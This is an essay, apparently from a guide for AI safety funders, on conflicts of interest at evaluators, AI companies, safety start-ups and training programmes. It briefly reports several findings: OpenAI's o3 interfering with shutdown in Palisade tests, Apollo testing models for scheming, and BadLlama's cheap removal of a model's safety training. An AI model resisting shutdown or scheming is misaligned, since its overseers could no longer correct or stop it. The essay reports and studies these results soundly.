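A narrower objection was that companies might compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests. A commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team answered that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made comparisons harder. ARC Evals, now called METR, has since moved away from that approach. Its best-known chart names each model and shows how far ahead some are of others.

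### A survey before the money went out

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was planning to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do, and tried to find out whether informed people would object. She expected the research to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, but believed that the benefits outweighed this harm.

Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse, so she asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the plan was net-positive or net-negative. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who did not answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. Eleven respondents said their first instinct was to feel torn.

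One critic argued that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra chose whom to ask, had considerable influence over funding in the field, and did not make the answers anonymous, so respondents had reasons to be agreeable. Cotra, who now works at METR, also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

The individual answers were more useful than the total. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared that tests would create a false sense of security and said nobody had a workable plan for what to do if the tests revealed danger. Habryka leaned towards funding, but spending $5 million to train models on a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, while smaller training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good. A funder can write that distinction into the conditions of a grant.

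### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI shows how an evaluator's other customers can complicate a grant. Seven researchers founded the nonprofit in 2022. Epoch said it would study trends in machine learning and improve forecasts of when AI would transform society. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it.

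Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and asked for it before the November announcement.

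OpenAI gave Epoch permission to disclose their partnership shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them.

A contractor for Epoch complained online in January 2025 that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the complaint concerned more than 60 people, most of whom had expected only Epoch to use their work.

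Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In a fuller account, Epoch said that it could not name OpenAI but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, which it had not done systematically.

OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of its researchers said that the company had kept this promise and had not used the benchmark to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not confirm this. Besiroglu said the withheld problems could be used to verify OpenAI's results independently, but Epoch was still preparing them.

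A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. For example, OpenAI could run FrontierMath after trying each of three training methods, compare the scores to see which method most improves mathematical reasoning, and use that method for its next model. OpenAI's researcher denied that this had happened with o3, but a promise not to train on the problems would not rule out this use.

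Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. It did not promise to stop working for AI companies, and its *Support us* page lists work for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI.

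### Mechanize

Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize in April 2025. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could eventually automate all work. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay for about another month. Mechanize's products closely resembled an evaluator's but were meant to make AI more capable. They were also suited to the end-to-end training that Habryka had warned about.

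Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants. He praised the founders' work at Epoch but said he was sad to see the new company, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site many AI safety donors read, Chris Leong argued that the founders had damaged trust, because researchers share information freely with a forecasting group when they don't expect its staff to use it in a company that speeds up AI. He thought the argument for funding Epoch had become significantly weaker and that Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money.

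Barnett defended Mechanize, arguing that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today and that no predictable long-term harms were large enough to outweigh them. He also denied misusing donations, writing that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks, data or tools. He thought it absurd that a past grant to an employer should permanently oblige someone to act on the donor's views.

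Leong replied that "meaningful" could be interpreted in many ways. Another commenter suggested that an obligation might reasonably last for a limited time, as in some professions. The founders had gained experience and reputations at Epoch, and they would keep that advantage even with a separate bank account and new tasks. But Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, described the arrangement as a fair exchange between people with partly different values, in which donors had paid for research and Epoch had produced it.

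Epoch's largest funder did not withdraw. Epoch lists the following grants from Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $8.6 million |
| 2026, to October | $26.1 million |

In 2026 alone, Coefficient gave Epoch more than in the previous four years combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave Epoch $646,000 that year. Leong's prediction about fundraising seems to have been wrong, at least for large funders. Coefficient's total AI giving also grew quickly, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that it thought better of Epoch.

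Funders could have foreseen part of what happened. When Coefficient made its first grant in 2022, Epoch had only just announced itself, and little suggested that a founder would start a company of this kind. From about the start of 2023, however, Barnett argued publicly and at length against slowing AI down. A funder who read his posts before the 2024 grant could have concluded that some staff might go on to speed AI up, though it would have been much harder to predict that three of them would start a company together.

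Screening for opinions would also have had a drawback, because if Epoch hired only people who expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts would tend to confirm what its donors already believed. Leong himself wanted forecasting groups to employ people with different views. A funder could still look for people who doubt the dangers but would be careful with colleagues' information, though that carefulness is harder to judge than a person's beliefs.

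### METR's rules and its time-horizon chart

METR handles publication more cautiously than Christiano recommended. When ARC Evals published its tests of agents in 2023, it left out full transcripts and more detailed descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. Its best guess was that a fuller report would reduce risk and that most people with a stake in the decision would approve. But some reviewers had significant concerns, so it held the material back, much as the principle of conformity recommends. It offered some of the material to safety researchers, AI companies and policymakers instead.

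ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes another check on the team, a committee that could advise staff on the most dangerous decisions and criticize them in public but could not overrule them. During the 2023 tests, a person supervised every run and approved every action an agent took while browsing the web. In 2026 some test runs affected real systems outside the tests, so a funder now also has to ask how an evaluator contains its experiments.

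METR also keeps secrets for the companies it works with. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The company may also review the report. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its public evaluation of GPT-5, including some of the model's longer reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, but readers cannot verify this.

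METR has tightened its rules on funding. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for evaluations, but was open to donations from their employees, except senior decision-makers. These donations had to make up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of these companies. However, much of its work depends on large amounts of free model use, which the companies could withdraw.

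Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand how companies train their newest models, and competes for them with companies whose pay is rising rapidly. An evaluator that refuses those companies' money therefore has to raise more from donors. If it can't, its staff may go to the companies instead.

METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to do each task, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work unsupervised for two hours.

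When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements have shown faster growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress leads to catastrophe, used the trend to estimate when AI could take over AI research. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, used the same trend in *2026: This Is AGI* to encourage founders to build businesses around agents that work for long periods.

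METR's *Why donate?* tells donors that the research is central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The chart's popularity is therefore part of METR's case for funding, although it doesn't show that the research has made anyone more cautious. METR also publishes findings that are less flattering to AI, such as an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A group that wanted to advertise AI would have little reason to run that study.

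The chart probably does more to inform governments than to attract investment, but no one has measured its effect on either. A funder who wants to reduce the chart's advertising effect could ask METR to stop ranking models by name and instead report when any model passes a threshold that matters for safety.

### Palisade Research and Apollo Research

Palisade Research, another nonprofit, demonstrates what AI systems can do, partly to persuade policymakers and the public to take the dangers seriously. For *BadLlama* (2023), its researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models for less than $200. They described the result but did not release the altered model. Their work showed officials that an open model's safeguards are easy to remove, but it also showed other people that removing them was worth trying.

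In 2025 Palisade tested whether models would let a person shut them down mid-task. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when told to allow it. Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task. Palisade had shown that a model could ignore an instruction, but ambiguous instructions were a more likely explanation than a desire to survive. A funder of dramatic demonstrations should therefore set aside money to have someone else look for ordinary explanations before the results reach the press.

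Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Unlike METR, it asks its clients to pay market rates. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), fees can't depend on the result, Apollo takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

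Charging for tests could let Apollo grow without relying on donors, and an AI company that pays for its own testing leaves more charitable money for other work. But the company can hire someone else next time, so Apollo, like a financial auditor, has a reason to remain agreeable even if no single fee depends on the result. A donor could pay for tests that no company would commission, such as a follow-up after a company has rejected Apollo's findings.

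### What to ask an evaluator

A funder should first ask for a complete account of an evaluator's funding, free computing and model access, and of its investments, including those of its staff. Epoch, for instance, invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. The funder can then ask what would happen if the evaluator's largest corporate supporter withdrew after a bad result. An evaluator that would have to close is less free to publish that result than one with a year of independent funding.

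The funder should check the contract to find out who will see the tasks. If a company will have access, the funder can require a written promise that the company won't use the tasks for training or for choosing between training methods. The funder can also insist that the evaluator finish a private set of problems before the company sees any others. Evaluators often can't share a contract, but the funder can still ask for just the terms on ownership and access.

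Before a test begins, the funder should find out what the evaluator will publish and who can change it. The company whose model is tested may have good reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but it should not be able to remove conclusions it dislikes. The report should state whether the company reviewed it. The evaluator should decide in advance whether to release its elicitation methods, since it will be under pressure to share them once the results attract attention.

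A funder has the least control over what an evaluator's staff do after they leave. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. The funder can still require that unpublished tasks belong to the evaluator and that staff lose access to them once they accept a job at an AI company or begin to set one up. Staff who leave still take their skills with them, so the funder should ask the people who design the tests what they would do if they left.

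## Money for AI companies and safety start-ups

Donors who worry about AI have sometimes backed the companies that build it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all received money or introductions from such people in their first years.

In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then a major donor to Yudkowsky's own institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. Thiel's venture capital firm became DeepMind's first large investor. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also bought shares, and Musk later said he had mainly wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly so that Google would not control advanced AI alone. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, hoping to develop AI more carefully. Each new company was partly a reaction to an earlier one, though nobody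 who helped DeepMind in 2010 could have foreseen all of this.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

OpenAI originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, including capabilities. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

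Open Philanthropy's reasoning began with the possibility that AI would transform the world within 20 years. If so, an organization building the most advanced systems would probably have far more influence than one that worked only on risks. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best examples of organizations building such systems. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would make safety research more respectable and create careers for people who wanted to do it. It distrusted plans that looked more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that could be useful in many situations to any particular line of research.

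At the time, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave an eighth as much to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

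Open Philanthropy considered some ways its partnership with OpenAI might go wrong. OpenAI had at first emphasized distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the danger or increase it, for example if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, but thought new ones might appear. It also disliked providing too much of any organization's income, but was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's.

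Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. In its published reasoning, it did not discuss whether its $30 million grant would speed up that work.

Open Philanthropy ended its explanation by disclosing personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to decide which organizations led the field, so OpenAI's own staff may have helped convince it that OpenAI was worth funding. Open Philanthropy had also consulted other AI companies and safety organizations, but it did not say how much weight it gave their views.

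### What a funder could have known in 2017

When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in March 2017, it knew that OpenAI wanted to build transformative AI, that unrestricted money could pay for capabilities research, and that a single director can be outvoted. It could therefore have estimated, even if poorly, how much the grant might speed up AI.

The funder had less reason to expect OpenAI to become a business. According to testimony reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, with Musk as majority owner, but the main negotiations took place after the grant. The funder could still have asked in March what OpenAI would do if donations ran short, and sought the right to be consulted before any change of structure.

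OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. By 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

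A funder who foresaw none of these events might still have made a reasonable bet. Open Philanthropy's more serious fault was leaving acceleration out of its published case, because it did not need to predict ChatGPT to see that funding an AI laboratory might help the laboratory build AI.

### What defenders and critics have said since

Karnofsky defended the grant on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in January 2023 and did not accept that it was net-negative. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, but he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place. More generally, he said a funder should study the downsides until further study yields little, then go ahead if the upsides still look larger.

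Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, went through old messages and talked to Karnofsky before estimating what would have happened without it. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at effectively zero. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or its other backers would have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI progress, and was quite sceptical that it had contributed to that progress.

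A critic answered with an analogy in which each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. A laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises that to 73%. If the laboratory already has $1 billion, success is almost certain and the extra money hardly matters. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion. He had also sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors fund laboratories that had a good story and modest progress.

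Donors don't always give what they pledge, though. Musk, OpenAI's main early donor, gave about $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, around a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. OpenAI might well have raised the grant money elsewhere, but it was a large sum to replace.

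The benefits are just as hard to check. One defender thought the grant might be Open Philanthropy's best, because the board seat had made OpenAI take alignment more seriously. Another commenter remembered a grantmaker saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that she could not describe them because they were confidential. Critics replied that the board had failed when it tried to remove Altman. A defender pointed out that forecasters had thought for a while that he might not return, and that if he hadn't, the seat would now look well worth the money. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after the three years, but does not seem to have published one.

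Hoffman argued in 2017 that the important thing OpenAI received was public support from a donor known for worrying about AI, rather than the money, and that each organization had lent the other its reputation. The defender who praised the board seat agreed that people mattered more than money. He guessed that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner, but he did not think the grant had caused most of them to join.

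The break-even calculation from the section on numbers applies here. Suppose these recruits brought dangerous AI forward by one year and the grant was responsible for 1% of that, or 3.65 days. If each day adds 27 in a million to the risk of a catastrophe, the grant added about 100 in a million. A board seat with a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point would roughly cancel that. Someone who puts the seat's chance at 5% will call the grant a success, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will call it a serious mistake, and neither estimate is absurd.

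The terms of the deal are easier to criticize than the decision to seek influence. OpenAI could keep the money and the endorsement no matter what happened later, while Open Philanthropy's influence depended on a board seat it had no permanent right to fill.

### The early investments in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in non-voting shares.

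Unlike a grantmaker, an investor hopes to get the money back with a profit. In a 2025 exchange with a critic, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have had venture capital from the start even if he had not invested. Second, how much he gives depends on how rich he is. Third, his giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

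The critic asked whether the safety work Tallinn funded had made up for the extra competition between AI companies. Tallinn did not claim to know. He replied that "sign uncertainty sucks" and that it comes up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates.

Tallinn and the critic disagreed most about what Anthropic had gained from its first investors. The critic thought that Anthropic would have been harder to start without them, and that the community might have deprived the company of staff and goodwill by refusing to support it. But the critic also acknowledged that refusing would have alienated the founders and lost the community any influence over them. Tallinn was certain that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. The critic then accepted that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

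But Tallinn conceded it was plausible, though unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors such as himself had helped Anthropic with its first recruits. He also agreed with the critic that investing in a company can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticize the company later. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said that the signalling problem had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and a colleague at the time. But he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

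Tallinn also believed that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. If he was right, his money was not quite interchangeable with a venture capitalist's. It may have given the founders more freedom to be careful, but it may also have made Anthropic more attractive to safety-minded researchers, some of whom would then have helped build more capable models.

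The returns on an early investment in an AI company could be very large. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion. An early investor who still owned 0.5% of the company would have shares worth about $4.8 billion, nearly five times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. The $500,000 grant in the earlier break-even example lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 10 in a million. If the investor spent the $4.8 billion on grants of the same size that were each a tenth as effective, together they would lower the risk by almost one percentage point. Using that example's figures, this reduction would offset the added risk from bringing dangerous AI forward by nearly a year.

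This calculation makes the investment look better than it may be, because it assumes that the money arrives in time. Tallinn acknowledged that he often cannot sell his shares when he wants to, and that his policy works badly if dangerous AI comes very soon.

### Testing the claim that it would have happened anyway

Any investor in a popular company can say that someone else would have provided the money. Suppose a company needs $80 million and ten investors each offer $10 million. If any one of them withdraws, the company still gets its $80 million, so each can truthfully say that their own decision changes nothing. But if three withdraw, the company falls short. If all ten reason this way, they will fund the company together while each feels that they had no effect on the result.

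Tallinn called it a fair criticism that he should judge a policy for people in his position, not only his own decision. How much a shared policy of refusing to invest could achieve depends on who would replace those who refuse. If the other nine investors are also worried about AI, the ten could delay the company by agreeing not to invest. If venture capitalists who don't share the worry are ready to invest instead, the agreement achieves much less, and the profits go to people who will not spend them on safety. Such investors were probably available by 2021. Fewer people were waiting to fund OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit and could offer donors no return.

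Even a replaceable investment can bring a company's research forward by a few months. That might hardly matter if the company is fourth in its field, since the three ahead of it set the pace, but it could matter a lot if the company is first.

A funder also has to apply the same counterfactual to benefits. If OpenAI would have carried on much the same without Open Philanthropy's money, then the money alone didn't make OpenAI safer, and the case for the grant depends entirely on what Karnofsky did with his board seat. Tallinn likewise can't count all his profits as a gain for safety without asking whether he would have made money another way. A diversified investor would also have grown richer, though much more slowly.

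The argument is weakest for things that only a safety-minded funder can supply. A venture capital firm can replace $10 million, but its support does not reassure a researcher wondering whether an AI company takes the dangers seriously. An investor in an AI company can therefore do more to limit the harm by being careful about endorsement than by worrying about how much they invest. Tallinn's critic suggested that investors with specific concerns about a start-up should publish them before investing, so that engineers considering a job there know what to watch for. This takes little effort, although founders may prefer investors who stay quiet.

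### Safety companies that need customers

Some founders want to sell safety tools, such as software that monitors AI agents or explains what goes on inside a model. Sales could pay for far more research than donors can, and a useful product may reach companies that would ignore a paper.

A safety start-up's work can drift towards capabilities even if everyone there still cares about safety, because customers pay for what helps them. A bank will pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes, but has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Customers ask the start-up's sales staff for accuracy and speed, and its managers hire engineers to meet those requests. Researchers whose work has no buyer then compete with those engineers for the same budget. Investors expect growth, so the managers cannot easily turn the customers away.

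Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, had investors mostly from the technology industry, but its founders said they kept control. They also adopted an internal policy restricting who could learn about research that might speed up capabilities. In June 2023, pseudonymous critics published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs: Conjecture*. They thought the company's research was weak for the money it had raised, saw no clear plan for balancing profit with safety, and advised people not to work there.

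Conjecture objected that the critics had largely ignored its main research plan, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI that reasons in limited, humanlike steps that people can check. This was a fair objection to how its research was assessed, but it left open what the company would do when safety and revenue conflicted. One of its products was a transcription tool, and selling transcription takes time away from safety research but does little to bring dangerous AI closer. Conjecture has not become a large developer of advanced AI, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became a prominent campaigner for limits on the technology.

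Goodfire, the interpretability company at the centre of the 2026 dispute over using a model's internals in training, is a harder case because its product is closer to AI research. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. For the newest investors to make ten times their money, Goodfire would have to be worth at least $12.5 billion, and it is unlikely to reach that value by selling only to people who worry about catastrophes.

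The methods that attract ordinary customers are also the disputed ones. Goodfire reported that it had roughly halved a model's false statements by training it with rewards based on its internal activity. Nearly every AI developer would like that result, whatever its views on safety. But Goodfire also studies scientific models, including one used to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Income from medical customers gives a company less reason to speed up general-purpose AI, so a funder should ask which customers a start-up expects to depend on in two years.

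A safety donor has almost no financial power over a company the size of Goodfire, because a $500,000 grant would be only 0.3% of its latest funding round. The donor could do more by paying for independent studies of the disputed methods. The same $500,000 may be enough to influence a start-up's legal structure early on, when it has three employees and no other funding offers.

### Legal and contractual limits

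Funders and founders have tried several ways to stop profit from overriding safety. The simplest is to restrict a grant to one project. US law already requires something similar when private foundations give to a business. They must get a written agreement, collect reports on the spending, and make sure the money serves a charitable purpose. A project can satisfy all these rules and still speed up AI, because the rules cover how the business spends the money, not what other people do with the results.

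Anthropic and Goodfire are public benefit corporations, and Apollo Research has become one. Directors of such a company may weigh its public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many of these companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, so a grant-maker that owns no shares cannot sue.

Other arrangements concern control of the company or investors' profits. FTX was a very large investor in Anthropic, but its shares had no votes, so it could not direct the company. Anthropic also created a trust that can choose most of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's for-profit arm originally capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, but OpenAI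 removed the caps when it restructured in 2025. When Google bought DeepMind, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never announced the members.

These limits have often failed when a lot of money was at stake, because the people they restrained could renegotiate them or threaten to leave. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. A funder should prefer terms that do not depend on winning such a confrontation. For example, it can pay in instalments, require the start-up to publish certain safety results, or make it give someone else control of a dangerous dataset before the first payment.

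### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

AI companies are now producing donors as well as receiving money from them. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% share of OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares, and in early job advertisements it offered to add three shares for every one an employee gave.

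Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the total at about $370 billion. At 10% a year, donors would give away about $37 billion annually. 80,000 Hours cites her range of $37 billion to $100 billion. The figure has spread widely. TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, was repeating an estimate from which his own organization expected to benefit most.

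These sums cover giving to all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, an independent model of the same fortunes, arrives at similar total wealth but only about $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, strictly defined, because it subtracts wealth that donors cannot yet sell, will not give away soon or will give to other causes. The model is a scenario, not a forecast. Even so, $6.84 billion is almost seven times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of the money also depends on share sales that had not happened when Ransohoff wrote. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, most of it would come from planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI.

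The people who judge AI companies may depend on those companies' success. Suppose a donor has pledged $1 billion of Anthropic shares to charity, and a campaign group asks for $10 million to support a law that would lower the shares' value by 5%. If the law passes, the donor's charitable fund will lose $50 million. Even a donor who seeks no personal gain has a reason to hesitate, because the law would seem to leave less money for charity. Grantmakers who hope for the donor's next gift may also hesitate, even if nobody asks them to.

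One critic argues that Anthropic's employees share so much information, social life and financial interest that their giving will lean in one direction, even without coordination. The critic also gives the best reply, that the company employs thousands of people with different views, some of whom may well fund the company's opponents. Donors' grants will be better evidence than either argument, provided that the donors or the funds they use publish them.

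The OpenAI Foundation and the company already share staff and advisers. Fortune (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who was still working for OpenAI, would lead the foundation's programme on the new challenges that more capable AI creates. Christiano, whose ties to Karnofsky appeared in the 2017 disclosure, has joined the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also sit on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI and attend the company's board meetings without a vote. Both men know the subject far better than most outsiders. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a funder with few experts, but a funder that relies on them needs somebody else to decide on grants to OpenAI's critics.

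Pooled funds put some distance between donors and grant decisions. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient has created funds for particular causes that outside donors can join. An employee who gives to one does not choose the individual grants, but the fund's staff still know where the money comes from, and Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. In the same article, Berger said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", which is also a reason to keep their shareholders away from decisions about who scrutinizes them.

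A donor can weaken the link between giving and a company's share price by selling the shares as soon as the law and the company's rules allow, then spreading the money across other investments. Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That removes his personal profit, but the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's value rises, so only a sale would remove the conflict completely.

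Organizations that scrutinize AI companies can also refuse money that comes from them, as METR does with donations from employees of the companies it evaluates. They can do this only if other donors or governments fund them instead. Funders whose wealth does not come from AI could help most by giving first to evaluators, watchdogs and campaigners, and leaving research that AI companies don't object to for new donors whose wealth does.

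## Training programmes and where their graduates go

AI companies need researchers, and safety funders help to supply them. Capacity-building grants pay for courses, fellowships, conferences and student groups that bring people into AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. One of its largest grantees is MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026).

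Some graduates of these programmes take jobs training a company's next model. Others join a safety team and later move to product work. A few start companies, as three Epoch researchers did with Mechanize. A programme can also train more people than the safety field can employ, and those who find no safety job have skills that AI companies want.

### Who gets the credit or the blame

A career usually has many causes. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, joined a weekly discussion group at Harvard, then attended a long workshop, a research bootcamp and an internship. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center before several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. If every programme takes full credit for his career, a funder who supports them all will count him several times. This double counting would also exaggerate the harm if a graduate went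 to work on capabilities.

A programme's effect on the AI industry also depends on what each graduate would have done without it. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a trading firm's offer before he tried AI safety internships. If someone like him had ended up on a capabilities team, the programmes that drew him in would have added a researcher to the AI industry. Programmes add much less when they train a machine learning student who was going to join an AI company anyway.

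Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has argued that the fellowship's graduates should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. Those researchers would be trying to do safety work anyway, so by this comparison MATS deserves less credit for its graduates' choice of field and more for their progress in it. But that progress also makes them more useful to any employer. In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, and 30 said it had strengthened their CV.

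### The 2026 debate over capacity-building

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient's capacity-building team, argued for this work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She started from the idea that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact. The argument depends on how easily people can change one another's careers, and Bergal thought they could do so quite reliably.

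Bergal's main evidence was a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organization that her team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Bergal warned that her team had found some respondents through the programmes themselves, that respondents may have thought of its grantees because it was asking the questions, and that the answers mostly reflected 2020 to 2022.

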